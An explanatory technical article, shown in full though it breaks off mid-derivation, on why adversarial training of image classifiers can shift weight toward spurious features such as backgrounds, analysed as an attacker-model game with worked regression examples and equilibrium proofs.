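# Why adversarial training can push classifiers toward spurious features: the game between attacker and model

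## What are core and spurious features, and what does adversarial training do?

Adversarial training is a way of training machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. During training, an attack program alters each image to raise the model's error as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and the model learns from the altered images. This is probably the most popular defence against such attacks, but it has side effects. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that one side effect is a heavier reliance on spurious features, which are parts of the input, such as the background of a photograph, that correlate with the right answer in the training data without determining it. The paper explains this effect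 as the outcome of a game between the attacker and the model.

### Core and spurious features

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The correct label depends on the bird's body, so a gull standing in a forest is still a waterbird. Bill, feet and plumage are therefore core features, and their link to the label holds wherever anyone uses the model. The background is a spurious feature. Water predicts the label "waterbird" because most photographs of gulls have water in them, but a sparrow pasted onto a lake is still a landbird.

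In Moayeri and colleagues' probabilistic definition, the label is independent of the spurious features given the core ones, so someone who knew the core features exactly would learn nothing more about the label from the background. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) uses a more visual definition, in which the core features of a class are always part of the object and the spurious ones tend to occur alongside it. Under either definition, the same pattern can be core for one label and spurious for another. In that paper's data, a feature that looks like a mountain is spurious for the classes Alpine ibex, ski and marmot, and core for mountain, valley and volcano. Spurious features can still help predict the label. For example, a flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is decent evidence that a matchstick is in the picture.

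A model may use the background even though the bird's body determines the label, because no model can identify birds perfectly from their bodies. Suppose that the model's prediction from the body is right 90% of the time, that the background matches the label in 95% of photographs, and that the two err independently. When they disagree, the background is right about twice as often as the body (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 against 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045). The most accurate rule is then to follow the background every time, which gives 95% accuracy. If half the birds of each kind in the test photographs stand on the "wrong" background, the same rule is only 50% accurate, while using the body alone would still give 90%. Distributional robustness is how well accuracy holds up when the test data differ from the training data, in this case because the spurious correlation no longer holds.

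The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training data had water behind them and 95% of landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained in the ordinary way, made no errors on the training images. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average (weighting each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data) and 60.0% on the worst combination. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest that very large models fit the training data perfectly by using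 the spurious feature for the majority and memorising the exceptions. In a synthetic version of the task, making the model larger no longer lowered accuracy on the worst group once they replaced the spurious features with noise.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that Waterbirds labels three landbird species as waterbirds, a known error that distorts scores on the worst group. Waterbirds is still a standard test, and Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) include it among their seven datasets in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. The failure it imitates also occurs in real applications. Singla and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on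 X-rays from new hospitals.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in the most damaging direction, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, classified an image by moving each input value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the original and the altered image. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the output mostly cancel, whereas the attacker picks the sign of every change so that the effects add up.

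The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. "Largest" needs a measure, and the usual measures are norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Consider the change (0.3, −0.4, 0) to an input with three values.

- Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
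- Its ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4.

With ε = 0.45, an ℓ∞ budget allows this change but the other two do not. For images, an ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels change. Values of ε are not comparable across norms. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 0.007 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.007, an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 1,054. Carlini and Wagner add that no norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

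How much damage a budget buys depends on the model. For a linear model there is an exact answer. Let the output be 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a core feature and x₂ a spurious one, and let ε = 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker shifts both inputs by 1 and moves the output by 3, the sum of the weights. Under an ℓ1 budget the best plan is to spend everything on x₁, which moves the output by 2, the largest weight. Under an ℓ2 budget the most the attacker can achieve is √5 ≈ 2.24, the Euclidean length of the weights. In each case the damage is ε times a norm of the weights, known as the dual norm of the one that measures the budget. (The same weights serve to illustrate the spurious share, the squared weights on spurious features divided by all squared weights. Here it is 1/5. Moayeri and colleagues call it NFS.)

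This arithmetic also explains why such tiny changes can matter. If a linear model has n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move the output by ε·m·n, and n is large for an image. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, its error rose to 99%.

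### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on an input x with label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

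Here E is the average over the data and δ is the change to the input. In the inner maximum, the attacker takes a given model and finds the permitted change to each example that raises the loss most, without changing the label. In the outer minimum, training chooses the model's parameters to minimize the average of these worst-case losses, so that the model withstands the attack.

A deep network offers no formula for the inner maximum, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent. For an ℓ∞ budget the procedure goes like this:

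1. Start from a random point within the budget around the training image.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times.
5. Update the model's parameters in the ordinary way, using the altered image with its original label.

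For the next batch of images, a new attack is computed against the updated model. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

A few such steps may not find the true maximum. But when they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which is decent evidence that other gradient-following attacks would not do much better. The training works up to a point. A network for handwritten digits that had 99.2% accuracy after ordinary training fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack. After adversarial training, a network of this kind kept 95.6% under the one-step attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. CIFAR-10 was harder. Adversarial training brought accuracy to 45.8% under a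 20-step attack, but accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

### Best responses and equilibrium

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that one can view adversarial training as learning to play a game against an adversary. Two ideas from game theory make this view precise, and a simple example introduces them. A burglar chooses between two doors of a house, with goods worth 3 behind door A and goods worth 1 behind door B. A guard watches one door, and the burglar gets nothing if he picks that door.

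A best response is a player's best choice when the other player's choice is held fixed. If the guard always watches A, the burglar's best response is B. If the burglar always goes to B, the guard's best response is to watch B, but then the burglar does better at A, and the cycle repeats. No pair of fixed choices is stable. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, and in this game it exists only if the players may randomise. The guard watches A three quarters of the time, and the burglar goes to A one quarter of the time. The burglar then gains 0.75 on average at either door, and the guard loses 0.75 on average whichever door is watched, so neither can do better by changing plan alone.

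In adversarial training, the model's parameters correspond to the guard's plan and the perturbations to the burglar's, and the attacker gains whatever the model loses. The min-max formula has the attacker move second, with full knowledge of the model, while an equilibrium treats the two choices symmetrically. The two can give different results. For example, a guard who must publicly commit to a single door will choose A and lose 1, which is worse than the equilibrium loss of 0.75. Sagawa and colleagues set out conditions, for a related problem, under which the order makes no difference. Roughly, the loss must be convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters and concave in the adversary's choice, and both sets of options must be convex, closed and bounded. The solution is then a saddle point, where each side's choice is a best response to the other's. Deep networks do not satisfy these conditions.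 Mądry and colleagues note that in their own problem the outer minimization is not convex and the inner maximization is not concave.

### Spurious is not the same as non-robust

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on what determines the label, while its robustness depends on the attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f from an input to a number, and code the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it correlates with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when the attacker changes each input to make y·f(x) as small as it can. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

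Suppose a feature averages +s for waterbirds and −s for landbirds, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.03. If s = 0.30, the signal is still 0.27 after the worst attack, so the feature is robust. If s = 0.02, the attacker can reduce the signal to −0.01, and a model that relies on the feature does worse under attack than one that ignores it. If the attacker could shift the feature by more than 0.30, it would be non-robust in the first case too.

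The two distinctions cut across each other, as these illustrative cases show (which column a feature belongs in depends on ε and on the norm):

| | Robust: the signal survives the attack | Non-robust: the attacker can cancel or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Core: determines the label** | The outline of the bird's bill and body | Faint barring on the feathers, a few brightness levels deep |
| **Spurious: only correlated with the label** | A broad expanse of water or forest behind the bird | A faint compression pattern that the water photographs happen to share |

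The min-max objective penalises reliance on the right-hand column. Nothing in it refers to the rows, so a wide stretch of blue water is, as far as the objective goes, as good a feature as a bill. (The table sorts features and does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots of one particular trained model and involve no feature of the data directly.)

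### The puzzle

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) concluded in *CausalAdv* that adversarial vulnerability arises because models focus on spurious correlations, and Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) reached much the same conclusion in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists background and colour among the likely causes. On this view, a model that has become hard to attack should rely less on such features. But in 2022 two sets of noise tests suggested that adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to backgrounds, relative to the object itself, than ordinary networks were. One set was by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, and the other was by Singla and colleagues.

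Part of the conflict may be verbal. Tang and colleagues describe spurious influences as generally imperceptible, which puts them in the bottom right cell of the table, while a lake behind a bird belongs in the bottom left. Moayeri and colleagues concede that the two camps may be discussing different features. That explains how a model could become harder to attack while still relying on backgrounds as much as before, but not why its reliance on them would grow.

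## Why would a model under attack turn to spurious features?

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect with a best-response argument. If the model uses only the core features, the attacker uses its whole budget to perturb them. The spurious features are worse predictors on clean data, but the attack leaves them unaltered, so the model does better by using them if the budget is large enough. If the model uses only the spurious features, the attacker perturbs those instead, and the model should go back to the core features. Neither extreme is stable, and the paper concludes that the model uses both at equilibrium. Every extra feature the model uses forces the attacker to spread the budget more thinly.

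The paper's argument takes one paragraph. It assumes that the game has an equilibrium and does not determine how much weight the spurious features get. A regression with two features is small enough that we can settle both points exactly.

### A game with two features

Suppose a model uses two measurements to predict a number Y, such as a score for how much a bird depends on water. The core feature, X_c, comes from the bird's body, and the spurious feature, X_s, is the amount of water in the background. The two are jointly normal with correlation ρ = 0.8, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The score is Y = X_c + W, where W is independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model predicts aX_c + bX_s, so its strategy is the pair of weights (a, b).

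The attacker sees both measurements and the true score, and can shift the measurements together by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε = 1. This limit is one standard deviation of either feature, which makes the attack much cruder than an invisible change to a photograph. The model's loss is the average squared error, and the attacker's gain equals that loss.

Without an attack, the best weights are (1, 0), and the loss is 0.01, the variance of the noise. X_s doesn't improve the prediction when the model already has X_c. In the earlier bird example, the classifier relied on the background because it misread one body in ten. Here the model receives X_c without error, so any weight on X_s is due to the attack.

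The model (1, 0) has an error of W on clean data. The attacker lowers X_c by 1 when W is positive and raises it by 1 when W is negative, which pushes the prediction further from Y in both cases. Shifting X_s would use up budget without changing the prediction, because its weight is zero. The attack increases the size of the error from |W| to |W| + 1 and the loss from 0.01 to 1.17.

Next, hold that attack fixed and let the model respond. This is ordinary least squares on the altered data. The altered core feature has variance 2, of which 1 comes from X_c and 1 from the shift. Its covariance with Y is 1 − E|W| = 0.920, slightly below 1 because the shift always opposes the noise. The best weights therefore solve

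2a + 0.8b = 0.920
0.8a + b = 0.8

which gives a ≈ 0.21 and b ≈ 0.64, and the loss falls to 0.31. The switch makes sense if one treats both features as noisy readings of X_c. X_s is 0.8X_c plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, so X_s/0.8 is a reading of X_c with noise of 0.75. The altered core feature is a reading with noise of 1. At this budget the background has become the better measurement of the bird's body.

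The attacker then adapts. Against (0.21, 0.64) the most damaging shift moves X_c by 0.31 and X_s by 0.95, so the attack has gone mostly to the spurious feature. The loss is now 1.20, a little worse than the 1.17 the model suffered before it reacted at all. A model that follows the informal argument for one step has gained nothing, and its next best response swings back towards the core feature. (Whether training keeps swinging like this is a separate question.)

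The other half of the argument also holds. A model that uses only the background reaches its lowest loss on clean data, 0.37, with weights (0, 0.8). The attacker then puts its full attack budget into X_s and raises the loss to 1.79. If that attack stayed fixed, switching to weights (1, 0) would lower the loss to 0.01.

The game is in equilibrium when the weights are about (0.44, 0.25) and the attack shifts X_c by 0.87 and X_s by 0.49. The table gives the loss for each set of weights under four conditions.

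| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | Attack aimed at (1, 0) | Equilibrium attack | Worst attack on these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
| (0.21, 0.64) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 1.79 |
| (0.44, 0.25) | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the equilibrium column, no other row beats 0.74, so the model can't do better by switching. The attacker can't either. Against (0.44, 0.25), it would get 0.64 by putting the whole budget on X_c and 0.38 by putting it all on X_s, compared with 0.74 for the split.

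At these weights the spurious share is 0.24, whereas ordinary training gives 0. If the correlation between body and background disappeared in new data, the model's loss without any attack would rise from 0.16 to 0.38, while the loss of a model with weights (1, 0) would stay at 0.01.

X_s helps only when the model uses it alongside X_c. Under its own worst attack, a model restricted to X_c can reduce its loss to 0.92, with a weight of about 0.47. A model restricted to X_s can do no better than ignore it and always predict zero, for a loss of 1.01. With both features, the loss is 0.74. Under this attack, X_s is useful as a second feature to put weight on, whether or not it is spurious. A second core feature with the same correlations would attract weight in the same way, but the background is the only redundant feature available in this game.

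### The loss under the worst attack

The numbers above come from a formula for the worst-case loss, which Moayeri and colleagues prove as their Theorem 1. It holds for any number of features and any of the usual norms. Below, θ is the vector of weights, θ_opt is the vector of weights that generates Y (here (1, 0)), and r = Y − θ·X is the model's error on a clean input. The derivation has four steps.

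1. A shift δ changes the error from r to r − δ·θ. The triangle inequality limits its size to |r| + |δ·θ|, and Hölder's inequality limits |δ·θ| to ε‖θ‖q, where ‖θ‖q is the dual norm of the weights. The attacker can reach this limit by choosing the most damaging direction and the sign that makes the existing error bigger. The worst squared error on an input is therefore (|r| + ε‖θ‖q)².
2. Averaging over the data gives E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖q·E|r| + ε²‖θ‖q².
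3. The clean error r is a sum of normal variables, so it is itself normal with mean 0. Call its variance σ². Then E[r²] = σ², and E|r| = c1·σ with c1 = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.
4. Setting c2 = 1 − c1² ≈ 0.363 and completing the square gives

L(θ) = c2·σ² + (c1·σ + ε·‖θ‖q)²

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the worst attack under an ℓ2 budget is δ = −ε·sign(r)·θ/‖θ‖. This attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, so at equilibrium it puts 24% of its squared length on X_s, which equals the model's spurious share.

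In the formula, c1·σ is the average size of the error before the attack, and ε·‖θ‖q is the amount the attack adds to it on every input. Their sum is the average size of the error under attack. The loss is the mean of the squared error, so it equals the variance of the error's size, c2·σ², plus the square of that average. For the weights (1, 0), the first two terms are 0.08 and 1, so the loss is 0.004 + 1.08² ≈ 1.17. At equilibrium they are 0.32 and 0.51, and the loss is 0.059 + 0.83² ≈ 0.74.

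The formula shows that using the spurious feature can lower the worst-case loss. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) keeps their total the same but reduces their Euclidean length, so the attack adds 0.71 to the error instead of 1. The standard deviation of the clean error rises moderately, from 0.10 to 0.33, because X_s tracks X_c fairly well. The worst-case loss falls from 1.17 to 0.98, and reducing both weights lowers it further.

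*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020), a forerunner of the theorem, derived the corresponding loss for an ℓ2 attack on uncorrelated features. The weights that minimize this loss are the true weights multiplied by one common factor below 1, so adversarial training shrinks the model's predictions but gives no weight to a feature whose true weight is zero. When features are correlated, adversarial training changes the direction of the weight vector as well as its length.

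Theorem 1 describes the goal of adversarial training under favourable assumptions. As Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge, it treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but in a photograph an object's colour may be spurious while its shape is core. The theorem also concerns the average over the whole population of data, but fitting to a finite sample is harder to analyse, even for ℓ2 attacks.

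### Is it an equilibrium?

The weights that minimize the loss in Theorem 1 are the best ones to commit to when the attacker moves second. As we saw with the guard and the burglar, the best commitment need not be part of a Nash equilibrium. Moayeri and colleagues refer to "the game's equilibrium" without proving that it exists, though the proof for the ℓ2 game is short.

Only one set of weights can be part of a Nash equilibrium. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that when one side gains what the other loses, every Nash equilibrium also solves the problem in which one side moves first. So the equilibrium weights must minimize L(θ). Moayeri and colleagues prove that L is convex. When the features are not perfectly correlated, L is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum.

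It remains to check that this point is a best response to the attack it provokes. Let s be the sign of r, and let h be the list of covariances between each feature and r. The attack turns the input X into X′ = X − εsθ/‖θ‖ and the error into r + εs‖θ‖. Now freeze the attack, so that s keeps its value on each example even if the model changes its weights. Against a frozen attack the loss is an ordinary squared error, and the weights are optimal exactly when the altered inputs are uncorrelated with the altered error:

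E[X′·(r + εs‖θ‖)] = 0

Multiplying out gives four terms:

h + ε‖θ‖·E[sX] − ε·E|r|·θ/‖θ‖ − ε²θ = 0

Because everything is normal, E[sX] = c1·h/σ and E|r| = c1·σ. The condition for a best response becomes

(1 + c1·ε·‖θ‖/σ)·h = (ε² + c1·ε·σ/‖θ‖)·θ

The other problem is to minimize L(θ) = σ² + 2c1·εσ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖². The gradient of σ² is −2h, that of σ is −h/σ, and that of ‖θ‖ is θ/‖θ‖. Setting the gradient of L to zero and dividing by 2 gives the same equation. The weights that minimize the worst-case loss are therefore a best response to the worst-case attack, and the attack is a best response to the weights by construction. The pair is a Nash equilibrium, so the loss is 0.74 whether the attacker or the model moves first.

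The match follows from what economists call the envelope theorem. When each input has a single worst attack, a tiny change in the weights changes the loss at the same rate whether or not the attacker readjusts.

For the two-feature game the condition says that h = κθ for some positive number κ, or written out:

(1 − a) − 0.8b = κa
0.8(1 − a) − b = κb

Solving these together with the definition of κ gives κ ≈ 0.82 and the weights (0.44, 0.25). We can also use the equations to prove the informal claim that the model uses both features. If b were 0, the second equation would force a = 1, and the first would then give κ = 0, which is impossible. If a were 0, the first would give b = 1.25, and the second would make κ negative. If the correlation were 0 instead of 0.8, the second equation would be −b = κb, so b would have to be 0, which matches the result for uncorrelated features.

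The proof used the fact that the worst attack is unique, which holds for an ℓ2 budget unless all the weights are zero or the clean error is exactly zero. Under other norms, several attacks can tie. For example, if the budget is ℓ∞ and the model gives X_s no weight, the attacker can shift X_s by any amount up to ε without changing the loss. The choice of shift still matters for the equilibrium, because if the attacker leaves X_s alone, the model may be able to reduce its loss by using X_s.

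At weights where several attacks tie for the highest loss, the worst-case loss has a kink, and each tied attack gives its own slope. If the weights minimize the worst-case loss, some average of those slopes is zero, and at equilibrium the attacker has to play the attack that matches that average. In general, this may mean choosing among the tied attacks at random. For a linear model with squared error, the attacker can use a single intermediate shift instead, because the tied attacks on an input all produce the same error and any average of them stays within the budget. So an equilibrium still exists, but not every worst-case attack is part of it.

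### Equilibria in other adversarial games

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies a related game in which a learner and a data generator choose at the same moment, with spam filtering as the main case. It proves that an equilibrium exists under much the same conditions as the result by Sagawa and colleagues. One condition is that each player's cost must be convex (bowl-shaped) in that player's own choice, and this fails for the attacker in the regression game. Squared error is convex in the shift, but the attacker wants to make it large, so the attacker's cost is the negative of squared error, which is concave.

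They also gave conditions for a unique equilibrium. These replaced an earlier theorem by two of them, after the third, Kanzow, found a flaw in its proof. Uniqueness matters in their setting because the spammer and the filter are not exact opponents, and if each plays its part of a different equilibrium, both may do arbitrarily badly. This cannot happen when one side's gain is the other's loss, because combining parts of different equilibria then gives another equilibrium.

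If the attacker can randomise, the loss no longer has to be shaped like an upside-down bowl. The attacker then chooses a probability distribution over shifts, and the average loss is linear in that distribution whatever the loss's shape as a function of the shift. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses this to show that the minimum and maximum can be swapped without changing the result if the loss is convex, the models form a convex set and the attacker may use any randomised rule within the budget. Squared error with linear models meets these conditions, but the paper does not prove the result for neural networks of fixed architecture, which don't meet them.

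They also used the same first-order argument as above to prove that a linear classifier with logistic loss has an equilibrium in which the attacker does not randomise. For ℓ∞ attacks, their result requires every weight to be nonzero. This excludes the case where the classifier gives a spurious feature zero weight, which is when the tied attacks arise.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They count mistakes instead of squaring errors, and they penalise the attacker slightly, either for each input moved or for the distance moved. They prove that no equilibrium exists without randomisation. With this penalty, the attacker moves only inputs close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to succeed. The classifier's best response is to change its answers in that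 zone, and the old attack is then no longer the best one. Without the penalty, they find an equilibrium in an example with two bell curves, but they call it trivial and pathological because the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary and the classifier can do nothing to stop it.

The equilibrium of the regression game survives a penalty for moving inputs, even though its attacker also faces none in the original game. Against the weights (0.44, 0.25), a full shift raises the squared error on every input by at least ‖θ‖² ≈ 0.26. With a penalty of 0.25 per input moved, or 0.25 per unit of distance, the same attack remains the best one. The penalty does not depend on the weights, so the model's best response stays the same too. A penalty affects the two games differently because squared error grows with every push, while a count of mistakes changes only when an input crosses the boundary.

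When the loss counts mistakes, both sides may need to randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example on a line. All inputs of one class sit at 0, while half of the other class sits at −1 and half at +1. The attacker may move each input by up to 1. One classifier puts the boundary at −½ and assigns everything to its left to the second class. Another puts it at +½ and assigns everything to its right to the second class. Each misclassifies 25% of inputs on clean data and 100% under attack. A classifier that picks between the two by coin flip misclassifies only 75% under attack, because the attacker must guess which way to move the inputs at 0. If the attacker always moves them to +1, the classifier can switch to the first rule and cut its errors to 50%, so the attacker must flip a coin too. When both do, neither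 can gain by changing strategy.

In the regression game, the model gains nothing by choosing its weights at random. Squared error is convex in the weights, so against any attack the average of two sets of weights does at least as well as a random choice between them. Averaging the two boundaries on the line doesn't guarantee this.

Meunier and colleagues prove that for any bounded loss with mild continuity properties, the game has approximate equilibria, as close to exact as desired, if both sides may randomise. An appendix adds a version for convex losses in which the model need not randomise. That version does not quite cover the regression game, because it also assumes a bounded loss, and squared error on normally distributed data can be arbitrarily large. The direct proof above does not need that assumption. Meunier and colleagues consider the convex version of limited use for classification,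 citing proofs that no convex loss is a good stand-in for counting mistakes under attack.

The features an equilibrium favours may or may not be the ones a designer wants. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) analyses a linear classifier whose features are either robust or non-robust. The game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and in every equilibrium the classifier gives non-robust features zero weight. This doesn't contradict the result for the regression game, because non-robust features are not the same as spurious ones. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) studies another special case, in which the decision boundary is assumed to be locally a straight line. It shows that a one-step gradient attack and a defence that adds random noise are best responses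 to each other.

The guarantees are weaker for deep networks. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a related game in which the adversary alters the data distribution. When the model moves first, a solution exists under continuity conditions that neural networks satisfy, provided that the parameters come from a closed and bounded set. The proof that a Nash equilibrium exists also requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which it is not for a deep network. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues applies to neural networks, but its equilibrium is a probability distribution over many networks, while ordinary adversarial training produces one. Moayeri and colleagues are therefore drawing an analogy when they extend the idea of an equilibrium from linear regression to image classifiers, and the evidence for it has to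 come from experiments.

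## Why does a larger perturbation budget shift weight toward spurious features?

The equilibrium of the two-feature game satisfies h = κθ, where h lists each feature's covariance with the model's error. The same equation defines ridge regression, a standard method that fits a linear model by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

E[(Y − θ·X)²] + λ‖θ‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives h = λθ, so κ is the ridge penalty λ under another name. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, then h = Σ(θ_opt − θ), and solving for the weights gives

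θ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ_opt

where I is the identity matrix. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, proved that the weights minimizing the worst-case loss under an ℓ2 attack have this form for normally distributed features with any invertible covariance matrix. They work mainly with noise-free labels and note that normal noise leaves the picture similar. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, the formula reduces to θ_opt/(1 + λ), which is the common shrinking factor that Javanmard and colleagues found.

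In ordinary ridge regression the analyst chooses λ. Here the budget determines it, together with the model's clean error σ and the length of its weights:

λ = (σ/‖θ‖) · ε(c1σ + ε‖θ‖)/(σ + c1ε‖θ‖)

Both σ and ‖θ‖ depend on λ, so the equation needs a numerical solution. But if the weights stay fixed, the right-hand side rises with ε. The old weights' norm is therefore too large for a bigger budget, and because the loss is convex, the new minimum has a larger λ. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) reports that when gradient training on one fresh example at a time converges, it also ends at a ridge solution, with a λ that depends on the learning rate as well.

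### How the penalty moves weight to the background

The two features in the example have a correlation of 0.8, so they mostly rise and fall together. Along the direction in which both increase equally, the data have a variance of 1.8. Along the direction in which one rises and the other falls, the variance is only 0.2. The true weights (1, 0) are a sum of one piece in each direction:

(1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)

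The first piece uses body and background equally, and the second subtracts the background. Ridge regression multiplies each piece by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance along that piece's direction. With λ = 0.5, the factors are 0.78 for the first piece and 0.29 for the second, so the second is too small to cancel the background. The core weight becomes 0.39 + 0.14 = 0.53, and the spurious weight 0.39 − 0.14 = 0.25.

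To ignore the background, in other words, the model needs weight along a direction in which the data hardly vary. That weight buys little accuracy, yet the attacker can exploit it as easily as any other weight, so it shrinks fastest when the budget grows. For a general correlation ρ, the ratio of spurious to core weight is

λρ/(1 + λ − ρ²)

which starts at 0 when λ = 0 and climbs toward ρ as λ grows.

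The table shows the two-feature game from no attack to a very strong one. The last two columns give the squared error on unattacked data, first with body and background still correlated at 0.8 and then with them uncorrelated.

| Budget ε | λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share | Error, correlation intact | Error, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
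| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 3% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 18% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 24% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 1.21 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 31% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 1.46 | 10.0 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 37% | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1.60 and above | none | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The spurious share rises until ε reaches the cutoff, while the spurious weight peaks at 0.25 when ε is about 0.92 and then falls. Past that peak the attack shrinks both weights, but the core weight falls faster, so the share keeps rising. Raising the budget therefore increases reliance on the background all the way to the cutoff if reliance is measured by share, but only up to about 0.92 if it is measured by weight. This difference matters when reading results that report only the share. The share is 0.4% at ε = 0.25 and 37% at ε = 1.46,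 yet a change of one standard deviation in the background moves the prediction by almost the same amount, 0.06 at the smaller budget and 0.07 at the larger.

Small budgets shift very little weight to the background. For the noise-free version of the problem, Xing and colleagues prove that the best weights under attack are exactly θ_opt when the budget is below a threshold, which for these two features is also about 0.48. Without noise, the model (1, 0) has no clean error. Moving a little weight to the background shortens the weight vector, which lowers the loss under attack by an amount proportional to ε², but it also creates clean error that the attacker can enlarge, which raises the loss by an amount proportional to ε. When ε is small, the increase is larger than the reduction. The noise in our example removes the threshold because the model already has some error at (1, 0), so any positive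 budget puts some weight on the background, though the table shows that this weight is small at first.

### The budget at which every weight is zero

Beyond a certain budget the model does best by ignoring its inputs and always predicting the average, which is zero here. To find that budget, start from zero weights and add a tiny weight vector of length s in some direction u. The loss changes in two ways, if we leave out terms in s²:

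1. The prediction now carries some information about Y, which lowers the loss by 2s·u·E[XY].
2. The attacker can now move the prediction by sε, always away from Y, which raises the loss by 2sε·E|Y|.

The best direction for u is that of E[XY], the list of covariances between each feature and the label, and the gain is then 2s‖E[XY]‖. Starting to use the features is therefore not worthwhile once

ε ≥ ‖E[XY]‖/E|Y|

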